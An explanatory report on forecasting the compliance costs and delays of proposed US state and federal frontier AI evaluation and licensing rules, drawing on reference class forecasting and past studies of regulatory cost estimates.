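# Forecasting the cost and duration of AI evaluation and licensing rules

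## What is being forecast and which AI rules are proposed

AI evaluation and licensing rules are laws that make the developers of powerful AI models disclose how they manage risk, submit to outside tests or audits, or obtain permission before release. Most cover frontier models, the largest general-purpose models, which lawmakers usually define by the amount of computation used to train them. The rules are aimed at severe harms, such as a model helping someone build biological or nuclear weapons, a large cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. California passed such a law in 2025, New York and Illinois followed, and members of Congress have introduced several bills.

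Each of these proposals comes with a prediction of how much it will cost or how long it will take. Sometimes an agency, a legislature's budget office or an industry group publishes a figure. Often the prediction is only implied. For example, a bill that gives an agency 180 days to write regulations implies that the agency can finish them in that time. An *ex ante estimate* is a prediction of a rule's cost or duration made before the rule takes effect, and the *ex post cost* is the cost that researchers measure after the rule has been in force. AI rules have almost no ex post record yet, so researchers have to judge how wrong the estimates might be from older rules in other fields, such as drug approval or nuclear licensing.

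Legislators have to decide with little evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may entrench policies that do not work, while acting too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. A cost estimate that is far too low makes legislators more likely to act too early, and one that is far too high makes them more likely to act too late. Judging whether an estimate is too high or too low requires first defining what is being estimated.

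### What "cost" and "duration" can mean

A developer's *compliance cost* consists of fees and compliance labour. The fees go to an agency or an outside assessor. The labour is the time that engineers spend running the required tests, lawyers spend writing the required documents, and managers spend answering an auditor's questions. The agency's own budget pays the officials who write the regulations and read the reports. Taxpayers fund that budget unless fees cover it, so adding the fees to the spending they fund counts the same money twice. The remaining item is the *cost of delay*, the value lost because the rules make a product come out later.

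For a developer, the sum is:

total cost = fees + (hours × wage) + (months of delay × value of a month)

In a hypothetical case, a developer pays $2 million in fees, and its staff spend 20,000 hours complying with the rule at $150 an hour, or another $3 million. The rule also delays by two months the release of a model that would earn $40 million a month in profit. The delay then costs $80 million, or 94% of the $85 million total. Halving the fees and paperwork would save $2.5 million, slightly less than releasing the model two days sooner.

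The delay term is also the hardest to estimate. The "value of a month" might mean one developer's profit or the benefit to everyone who would have used the model, and the two can differ greatly. A developer loses a full month's profit if a successor will replace the model on a fixed date, but much less if the model's entire commercial life shifts back by a month. Each firm also loses fewer customers if the rule delays its competitors equally. Only the delay added by the rule counts, so a 45-day government test that runs alongside 30 days of the developer's own launch preparations adds 15 days. An estimate that covers only fees and labour can miss most of the cost, even if it gets those right.

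Durations are just as easy to confuse. Agencies tend to report their speed by the *review clock*, which runs from the formal acceptance of an application to the agency's action. The applicant experiences the *total elapsed time*, from first preparations to permission. Suppose an applicant prepares for five months, waits a month for the agency to accept the file, goes through three months of review, and takes two more months to answer questions while the review clock is paused. The agency has met a 90-day deadline even though the whole process took 11 months.

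A new regime also needs time to start working, because somebody has to write the regulations, hire the staff and find the assessors. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work*, trade groups that fought the audit requirement in Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, called it premature because there were no certified auditors, established audit methods or canonical safety standards. NYU Stern considers this argument weak, but it is a forecast that events can prove right or wrong. The harm from a slow start depends on the rule. A law that forbids release without a certificate would block every developer until somebody can issue certificates, whereas a law that only requires a yearly audit would lead to some late audits.

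### Four designs, sorted by what can hold up a release

AI rules are best sorted by what must happen before a developer can legally release a model, because delay can outweigh everything else.

- Disclosure: the developer must publish documents about its models and safety practices. It writes them itself, so it controls the timing.
- Audit without a veto: an outsider checks the developer or its models on a schedule and reports the findings. A bad report may bring penalties or embarrassment, but the release does not wait for a good one.
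- Testing with a deadline: the developer must give a tester access before release, and may go ahead once a fixed number of days has passed.
- Licensing: release is unlawful until an authority permits it, however long the authority takes.

Nearly all the cost of disclosure and audit rules is fees and labour, which a forecaster can estimate from staff numbers and market rates. A testing deadline caps the delay, but licensing does not, so under licensing the delay is potentially the largest cost and also the least predictable. Real bills mix these designs. Some also add an emergency power to stop a model, in which case the expected delay depends on how often officials use it.

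### Disclosure and audit in the states

California's SB 53 is the model for disclosure rules. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the law leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in several states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, are converging on the same core duty to publish a safety framework. According to NYU Stern, New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement as well, but dropped it after months of negotiation. Illinois kept its audit requirement, which obliges developers to have independent auditors confirm that they follow their frameworks.

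The Massachusetts Senate has gone further. The underlying bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. A system card (the technical document that most large developers already issue with a model) is enough if it contains the required information. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These provisions require disclosure, which is inexpensive for a developer that already writes system cards.

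An amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), adds the outside checks. A large developer would have to:

- publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days;
- hire a third party each year to audit its compliance;
- engage an independent evaluator for each category of catastrophic risk within 30 days of every risk report, and in any event at least once every 120 days.

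That means at least three evaluations a year. The evaluator gets access to the developer's most capable models, including unreleased ones, and publishes its own report, in which it must state whether it disagrees with the developer's claims. These requirements don't prevent the developer from releasing a model. Because evaluations are scheduled by date, a developer could finish one, release a new model the next day and sell it for almost four months before the next evaluation was due.

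Under the provision, the audit and evaluation duties would begin on 1 January 2027 for developers already over the threshold. The state attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to produce a plan for the evaluation industry, including standards for who qualifies as an evaluator. Developers might therefore have to hire evaluators before the state has set those standards.

It is uncertain whether any of these rules will become law. Senators attached them to a $575 million economic development package, which they passed early on 24 July 2026 (Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2026, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*). *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) described the proposal as an attempt at the most stringent state safeguards in the country. The House version has no frontier AI provisions, and as of 6 December a conference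 committee had had the two texts since 30 July (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The session ends on 5 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. In early December lawmakers were still not certain that every pending proposal would reach the governor in time (Lisinski, 2026, *Amid legislative freeze, annual spending bill is already one of the latest*). The Senate text has a start date of 1 January 2027, so an agreement on the last day of the session would come four days late unless the negotiators changed that date.

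### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as Massachusetts, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and sorts developers into tiers by their finances over the preceding 36 months:

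| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report before or at deployment; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit; registration and fee |
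| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

The FRONTIER Act would license assessors, not models. To get a license, a private body called an *independent verification organisation* (IVO) would apply to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, show that it is independent of the AI industry, and submit its proposed methods for approval. A licensed IVO would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk. It would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer could release models before, during and after the assessment.

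Under the Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. This registration resembles a licence, but the statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the developer can file it without an official first approving a model. The Act therefore belongs with audits that carry no veto. A forecast that used drug approvals as the comparison would include a wait that the bill does not impose.

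It does contain one way to stop a model: the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only on a fresh finding. The expected cost depends on how often officials issue these orders. At the invented $40 million a month used earlier, a 45-day order would cost the developer $60 million. If one release in a hundred drew such an order, the expected cost per release would be $600,000.

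Delay could also arise informally. An IVO can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer failed to act. This risk gives the IVO a reason to press for caution, and a developer might hold a model back for a few weeks to avoid a bad report. The text doesn't show how large this effect would be.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations, covering the minimum content of safety frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and the changes to a model or framework that trigger new duties. Frameworks, audits and registration would fall due after one year. The IVO requirement has no fixed date. For a developer already in the top tier, it would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client. If the regulations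 and the first such licence were both issued on day 180, the requirement would start about 18 months after enactment, and each month of delay in the regulations or the licence would push it back by a month. Massachusetts instead sets a fixed date, so its requirement could take effect before any evaluators are qualified.

The Under Secretary may raise the Act's compute and revenue thresholds but not lower them, so the number of covered firms depends partly on future decisions. The Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Trahan summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. A national estimate that adds state compliance costs to federal ones could therefore include the cost of state duties that the federal law had displaced.

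The bill remains a proposal. As of mid-September, none of the 11 bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Voluntary tests, a 45-day wait and a power to block

The executive branch has taken a lighter approach with an executive order of June 2026 that provides for voluntary evaluation. A developer can decline without breaking any rule, and one that takes part waits only as long as it chooses. The order therefore fits none of the four designs, but it still takes staff time and draws on the government's testing budget.

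A Senate bill to create an AI Safety Board would have required developers to give the board 45 days of access to a model before releasing it. Opponents blocked the bill on 30 September 2026. Unlike the 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, this access period would have applied to covered releases whether or not anyone suspected a danger. At $40 million a month, it could have cost up to $60 million per release, or less if the developer used the time for work it had to do anyway.

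Other senators have been negotiating a bill that would give the government a stronger power. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on 11 September that the draft would let the government block the release of certain models. It would also place a "duty of care" on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had published no text by 14 September, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

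That disagreement matters considerably for a forecast. If release is lawful unless the government steps in, most models face no wait, and the rare blocked model waits for as long as the courts take. If developers must first complete government tests, every covered model waits. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the November election.

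### Permission before release

The federal bill closest to licensing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it deployed the model anyway. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight.

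The bill makes release conditional on complying with the programme, not on getting a passing grade. In practice, this would probably work much like a licence, because the developer would depend on the department's view of whether it had complied and could not go ahead automatically after a fixed number of days. The bill has not passed, and it too lapses in January.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already requires a pre-market check, but for different products than the American proposals cover. The Act bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before sale, the provider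 must complete a *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that the system meets these requirements, and must repeat it after a substantial modification. The EU has postponed the start dates for the high-risk duties.

Whether the assessment can delay a sale depends on who carries it out. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the provider does it, and the cost is mainly labour. For some biometric systems, and for many products that already needed outside certification under other EU law, it must be done by a *notified body*, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised to do assessments. The product cannot go on sale without that body's certificate, so for the seller this works like licensing, and a shortage of notified bodies would directly delay sales.

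General-purpose models, the kind that the US bills target, do not go through conformity assessment. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission when a model passes this threshold, but does not need the Commission's approval to release it. Estimates of the cost of conformity assessment therefore apply to products such as hiring software and medical devices, and do not measure the cost of regulating a frontier model.

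## Forecasting from records of similar cases

One could forecast how long the FRONTIER Act's regulations would take by asking whether officials could hire staff, draft the text and answer comments in the 180 days the bill allows. This is the *inside view*, a forecast based on the details of the plan. Forecasters who take the *outside view* start from how long similar cases took and consider the details later, if at all. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people rely too much on the inside view, even when they know how similar cases turned out.

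### The planning fallacy

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts how a team that included Kahneman set out to write a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the team would need to finish, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, but had not used this record in making the first estimate. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

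This is the *planning fallacy*, the belief that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. The curriculum story is an anecdote, but experiments have found the same pattern. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students in Canada who were close to finishing an honours thesis. They asked each student for a best estimate of the submission date, and for the dates to expect if everything went as well or as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis was submitted.

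Students' best estimates of how long their theses would take averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5 days. Fewer than 30% of the students finished within their best estimate. Their worst-case estimates averaged 48.6 days, and just over half the students missed even those.

The estimates were still informative, because students who predicted a longer time tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days. A forecaster could therefore scale the estimates up. The theses took 1.64 times as long as predicted on average, so a similar student's estimate of 30 days would become about 49.

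In a further experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about their plans for the work, and only 7% were about past experience. The bias disappeared in another experiment when Buehler and colleagues told students to connect their past experience to the prediction. Observers who predicted other people's completion times made the opposite error, guessing too long, so the direction of an error can depend on who makes the forecast.

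Cost estimates for public projects have a second source of error, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. Promoters understate costs on purpose to win approval. With AI rules, a bill's sponsor gains from a low estimate and an industry opponent gains from a high one. A record of past errors reflects both honest optimism and deliberate distortion, so a forecaster can use it to correct for both without knowing which caused the errors. This correction works only if people with similar motives produced the old estimates and the new one.

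### From past overruns to an uplift

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a calculation. Flyvbjerg describes three steps:

1. Choose a class of past cases that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new case.
2. Divide the actual cost or duration of each case by its estimate, and arrange the results as a distribution.
3. Decide how large a risk of exceeding the forecast is acceptable, and read the matching *uplift* off the distribution.

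In symbols, with *p* for the accepted risk:

overrun = actual ÷ estimate − 1

uplift(*p*) = the (1 − *p*) quantile of past overruns

forecast = estimate × (1 + uplift)

The (1 − *p*) quantile is the overrun that a share 1 − *p* of past cases did not exceed. Suppose an agency planned to finish each of ten reviews in 10 months, and they took 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 13, 16, 20, 25 and 40 months. The overruns range from −10% to 300%. If a 50% risk of running late is acceptable, the uplift is 30%, because at least half the reviews took 13 months or less. For a 20% risk, the uplift is 100%, the eighth-smallest overrun, and for a 10% risk it is 150%, the ninth-smallest. The forecast for a new review with a six-month plan would be 7.8, 12 or 15 months, depending on the acceptable risk.

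Ten cases give a poor estimate of the high quantiles. If the reviews are random draws from their class, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten reaches the class's true 90th percentile. With 20 cases, the chance falls to 12%. Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, considers a class of fewer than 20 cases too small for proper use of the method.

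The UK government adopted uplifts of this kind for large transport projects in 2004. For roads, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used 172 completed projects, of which 80% had overrun by 32% or less. The planner of a £100 million motorway who accepted a 20% risk of overrun would therefore budget £132 million. The uplift was 15% for a 50% risk and 45% for a 10% risk. The engineering firm Ove Arup first used the uplifts that October on a proposed Edinburgh tram line. The promoter had estimated the cost at about £320 million, made up of a £255 million base and a 25% allowance. Applying the 57% rail uplift for a 20% risk to the same base gave £400 million.

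An uplift suits only estimates like those in the reference class. The current UK figures apply to base costs, so adding them to an estimate that already includes a contingency would count the same risk twice. The uplift also depends on the stage of the project. For roads, Oxford Global Projects found a median overrun of 16% however early in planning the estimate was made, but the uplift for a 20% risk of overrun was 47% at the final business case and 108% at the first outline. An estimate attached to a newly introduced bill is probably more like one made at the first outline, since legislators may still change what the bill requires.

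Kahneman and Tversky's original correction was slightly different. As *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) sets it out, the forecaster makes an intuitive estimate and then moves it towards the average outcome of the class, moving it further where predictions are less reliable. In its simplest form:

corrected forecast = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

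Here *r* measures how well past estimates tracked outcomes, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. If similar reviews averaged 20 months and the planned duration is 10, an *r* of 0.6 gives a forecast of 14 months and an *r* of 0.2 gives 18. If *r* is 0, the plan has no effect and the forecast is the class average. A proposal with no estimate of its own has nothing to uplift, so the class average is the natural starting point for it too.

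### Long delays and unfinished cases

Durations tend to be right-skewed, with many cases near the plan and a few very long ones, as is well documented for US environmental reviews. This is partly because a review planned for 10 months can finish at most 10 months early but any number of months late. Delays also cause further delays, for example when missing data forces an agency to repeat a public consultation. The few long cases raise the mean but not the median (the middle case). In the invented reviews, the median is 13 months and the mean is 16.9.

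The gap between the median and the mean can be larger in real data. Among 112 building projects in Oxford Global Projects' data, the median schedule overrun was 5% and the mean was 32%, even after the analysts had removed the highest and lowest 5% of cases.

The median suits a single developer who wants a completion date with even odds of being met, but an agency that has to staff ten such reviews needs the mean. The ten invented reviews took 169 months in total, and allowing the median of 13 months for each would cover only 130. Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% uplift to investors with many projects because savings on some will offset overruns on others, but with skewed data the savings are too small to do so. The expected cost of delay also depends on the mean. The mean delay in the invented reviews was 6.9 months and the median was 3, so at the hypothetical $40 million a month used earlier,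 a forecast based on the median would understate the expected cost by $156 million per review.

Leaving out unfinished cases causes a different error. Four of the 37 thesis students had not finished when Buehler and colleagues closed their records two semesters after the survey, and the 55.5-day average leaves them out. If two semesters lasted about 240 days, the average for all 37 was at least 75 days. Statisticians call such cases *censored*, meaning that the forecaster knows only the minimum time they will take. The problem is worst in a new regime. Two years after a licensing law takes effect, every completed review has taken less than two years, however slow the agency is.

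Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, also uses the unfinished cases. Suppose four reviews have finished, after 6, 9, 12 and 18 months, and six are still open after 10, 10, 11, 20, 24 and 30 months. The median of the finished reviews is 10.5 months. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, calculates at each completion the share of reviews open at that point that continued past it, then multiplies these shares together.

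| Month of completion | Reviews open just before | Share that continued | Estimated share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 9 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 12 | 5 | 4/5 | 64% |
| 18 | 4 | 3/4 | 48% |

Three unfinished reviews drop out of the count between months 9 and 12 because they have been open for only 10 or 11 months. The estimated share of reviews still unfinished first falls below half at 18 months, so the estimated median duration is 18 months instead of 10.5.

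The method assumes that reviews that dropped out of the count will continue like others that had lasted as long. Withdrawn applications break this assumption because applicants tend to withdraw those that are going badly. A forecaster should separately estimate the chance that a review never finishes, as the curriculum expert did with the 40% of teams that gave up.

### Does the method beat ordinary estimates?

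Most of the evidence comes from construction. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) used real project data to compare reference class forecasting with two common alternatives. These were Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates many possible versions of a project, and earned value management, which extrapolates from progress and spending so far. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time.

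Accounts differ on how many projects that test covered. Oxford Global Projects reports that, in a comparison on 56 construction projects, the narrowest class, projects from the same company, gave the most accurate cost forecasts. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes data from a single project, which the researchers compared with four classes. If the test used only one project, its result is much weaker evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere.

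In a larger test, *Efficacy of Estimation Methods in Forecasting Building Projects' Costs* used 316 Turkish public buildings to set up several forecasting methods and a separate 104 to test them. According to Oxford Global Projects, reference class forecasting was the most accurate when it started from rough estimates made before the design stage. Regression and a type of neural network did better once detailed designs existed. The outside view therefore seems to have the greatest advantage when little is known about the project, and someone forecasting the effects of a bill is in the same position.

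The gains can be small. *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, by Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, reports preliminary results from 52 projects, in which the method improved accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points for time and 2.6 for cost. When the researchers also used the variance of past errors to set the uplift, the forecasts became less accurate than the original estimates, by 6.4 points for time and 4.1 for cost. They suggest that the larger uplifts overcorrected. A forecast set high enough to be safe in 80% of cases will be too high for most of them, so it is a poor best guess.

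The UK uplifts have had the longest trial in government. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) collected data on 39 large transport projects that the UK approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. Their costs exceeded the budgets by 5% on average, compared with 38% in an earlier Treasury study of 50 public projects. The government aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of the projects stayed within it. US agencies used Monte Carlo simulation and aimed for a 70% chance, but only 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget.

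This is good evidence that uplifts make budgets more realistic, but weaker evidence that they predict the costs of individual projects well. Raising every budget reduces the average overrun even if planners are no better at telling which projects will be expensive. The UK results still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Park's "before" figure comes from a separate study that was not limited to transport, and the "after" sample leaves out cancelled and unfinished projects. Beating the 50% target could also be luck, because well-calibrated budgets would do at least this well about one time in ten. The American shortfall is probably too large to be due to chance.

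Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and describe the findings as generally positive but with important caveats. Some studies found no benefit. Fridgeirsson saw no clear reason for Iceland's road authority to adopt the method, because its existing forecasts were fairly accurate. Themsen followed a Danish public megaproject and concluded that uplifts had not improved its estimates. According to several of the articles, promoters who expect an uplift can lower their initial estimates, and the old ratios of actual to estimated cost then no longer apply.

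A forecast that is too high also does harm. Jenkins and colleagues studied 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasts would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs, and the economic performance of the whole group would not have improved.

There is little evidence from outside engineering. Oxford Global Projects cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues with 399 political forecasters, in which training in probabilistic reasoning made predictions more accurate. Using comparison classes and base rates contributed most to the gain. This supports taking the outside view on political questions, but it does not provide an uplift to apply to a regulatory agency's estimates.

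### Choosing the class

Every case belongs to many classes, and the forecast can depend on which one the planner uses. A British IT project, for example, belongs to the class of all IT projects and to the class of British ones. In Oxford Global Projects' data, the schedule uplift for a 20% risk is 58% for 1,318 IT projects worldwide but 140% for the 36 in the UK. A 10-month plan therefore becomes a forecast of 15.8 months using the worldwide class and 24 months using the British one. The order reverses for cost overruns, at 50% worldwide and 30% in the UK, so a planner cannot assume that British IT projects do worse overall.

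The uplift can also change within a single type of project. The 2004 uplift for rail at a 50% risk was 40%, based on 46 projects. By 2020, the class had grown to 355 projects and the uplift had fallen to 19%.

*Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) treats the conflict between the size of a reference class and its similarity to the new case as fundamental to the method. A broad class gives a stable distribution of cases that may have little to do with the new one, while a narrow class gives relevant cases but too few of them. Servranckx and colleagues measured this trade-off by matching projects on increasing numbers of properties, such as industry and size. The average improvement in time forecasts rose from 2.2 percentage points with one property to 6.9 with five, then fell to 6.6 with six. They had only 52 projects, so the best number of properties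 could easily differ in another dataset.

Deciding whether two groups are different enough to separate takes judgement as well as statistical tests. The test that Oxford Global Projects mainly relied on found no significant difference between the cost overruns of British and foreign roads, but three other tests found a clear one. When samples are small, failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups are alike. The six British bridges and tunnels in the data had a median cost overrun of 51%, compared with 20% for the full international class, yet the difference was not statistically significant.

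To avoid trying different sets of cases until one gives a convenient answer, a forecaster can state the selection rule before looking at the outcomes. The forecaster would list the features that qualify a case, start from a large pool, and keep every case that meets the rule. This works less well where the outcomes are common knowledge, because anyone who already knows that nuclear licensing is slow can write a rule that includes or excludes it.

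Forecasting from several reference classes shows how much the choice of class matters. If the forecasts are similar, the choice has little practical effect. If they are 15.8 and 24 months, the final range should include both figures unless there is a reason to prefer one class.

A forecaster can also keep a broad class and give more weight to the cases most like the new one. Suppose the three slowest of the ten invented reviews are the most like the new case, and each counts double. The median then rises from 13 to 16 months, and the forecast for a 20% risk rises from 20 to 25 months. In an experiment by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, forecasts that weighted cases by similarity were more accurate than regression models. But the weights came from people's judgements of similarity, so the forecaster's hopes can influence the forecast again. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks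 Projects* (2017) warns of the same problem when forecasters adjust for a project's special features, and would allow such adjustments only on strong evidence that the project is better or worse than past ones. Other researchers have proposed calculating the weights from data, but these methods have had little testing so far.

Some cases have no close precedent. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan, whose work Cantarelli and colleagues discuss, propose comparing one with projects of similar novelty and complexity in other fields. Forecasters assessing a frontier AI audit law also have to use records from other fields. The usefulness of those records depends on whether the causes of delay in those fields, such as a shortage of qualified assessors or a long wait for permission, would also be present under the new law.

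## How predicted costs of past regulations compared with actual costs

Construction projects usually cost more than their planners predicted, but studies comparing the predicted and actual costs of government regulations have tended to find that agencies overestimated costs more often than they underestimated them. If the same were true of AI rules, forecasters should lower official estimates rather than raise them. That depends on why the past estimates were too high and whether the same reasons apply to audits.

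### A comparison of 25 rules

The best-known comparison is by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. They searched the literature and asked more than 50 experts for rules that had both a cost estimate from the regulating agency and a fairly detailed later study, usually by an independent researcher. Several experts recommended rules that turned out to have no detailed later study. They found 25 rules that qualified, of which 18 came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), four from California, and three from other countries.

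The researchers called an estimate accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's own error range, or within 25% of the estimate if the agency gave a single number. They left out industry's estimates, because firms have a motive to exaggerate. They also left out indirect costs such as discouraged investment, which nobody had measured for individual rules.

| What the agency predicted | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
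|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Size of the reduction | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The paper's abstract gives six underestimates of total cost, but its results contain only two, both for small rules. The results do include six rules whose cost per unit was higher than predicted. A unit is usually a ton of pollution, but for some rules it is a vehicle or an acre of crops.

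An estimate of a rule's total cost can be wrong even when the estimated unit cost is right, because the total also depends on how much the rule makes firms do. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each on equipment, for a total of $20 million. If 150 plants turn out to need the equipment, the total is $30 million, although the estimate per plant was correct. If 200 plants need it and each spends $100,000, the total is $20 million as predicted, but only because the errors in the two parts of the estimate cancel out.

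Neither the EPA nor OSHA consistently overestimated or underestimated unit costs. The EPA's estimates were too high for three rules and too low for four, and OSHA's were too high for three and too low for two. Both agencies still tended to overestimate total cost, mainly because their rules achieved less than they expected. Of the 12 rules whose total cost was overestimated, the unit cost estimate was too high for seven, about right for two and too low for three.

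### Why the actual costs were lower

The usual explanation for overestimated costs is unforeseen innovation. Agencies generally base their estimates on existing technology, and firms then find something cheaper. In 1974, OSHA limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make PVC. OSHA's technical consultant had predicted a cost of $1 billion, but the industry spent between $228 million and $278 million. Within a year of the rule, a new process for stripping the gas out of the plastic was on the market.

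Some of these savings would have happened without the rule. Textile mills controlled cotton dust for about $83 million a year instead of the predicted $280 million, largely because foreign competition had pushed them to modernise. Other savings may have depended on the years an industry spent fighting a proposal, which gave it time to find cheaper methods. In those cases, the first estimate might have been about right if the rule had taken effect at once.

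Incomplete compliance also lowers spending. OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel firms would spend about $91 million to meet a 1976 standard for coke ovens. They spent $5–7 million, largely because they did not fully comply. Employers met OSHA's lead standard mostly with protective gear and better hygiene instead of the engineering changes the agency had priced, and lead levels in the air in their plants still exceeded the legal limit in 1994. In four of the 12 overestimates, compliance differed substantially from what the agency had assumed, and the agency had not overestimated the unit cost in any of those four.

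A third cause is that rules change after their costs have been estimated. US agencies publish a proposal, take comments and often soften the final version. Morgenstern and Landy found cost-saving changes during the development of all 12 rules they studied. Harrington and colleagues suspect that agencies often fail to update the estimate, especially when the changes come days before publication, but their evidence is anecdotal.

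Some cost estimates were meant as upper bounds. Many US pollution laws require the regulator to identify an available technology that can meet the standard. The agency bases its estimate on the cost of that technology, but firms use it only if they find nothing cheaper. The EPA office that wrote industrial water-pollution limits routinely aimed for an upper bound, partly because a low estimate could weaken a rule in court.

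Innovation lowers the cost of achieving the same result, while incomplete compliance lowers both a regulation's cost and its benefits. A forecast of what firms will spend should allow for both causes, but an estimate of the cost of full compliance should allow only for innovation.

### European and newer reviews

*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) collected ten reviews that compared predicted costs with actual costs. In every one, overestimates outnumbered underestimates, though the margins varied widely. The largest review, published in 2005 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that checks federal rules, had comparable figures for 40 rules. In 2006, MacLeod and colleagues reviewed eight British rules, and Oosterhuis and colleagues reviewed five EU environmental laws.

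| Review | Rules with a result | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | 19 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| OMB's 2005 review | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues (UK) | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
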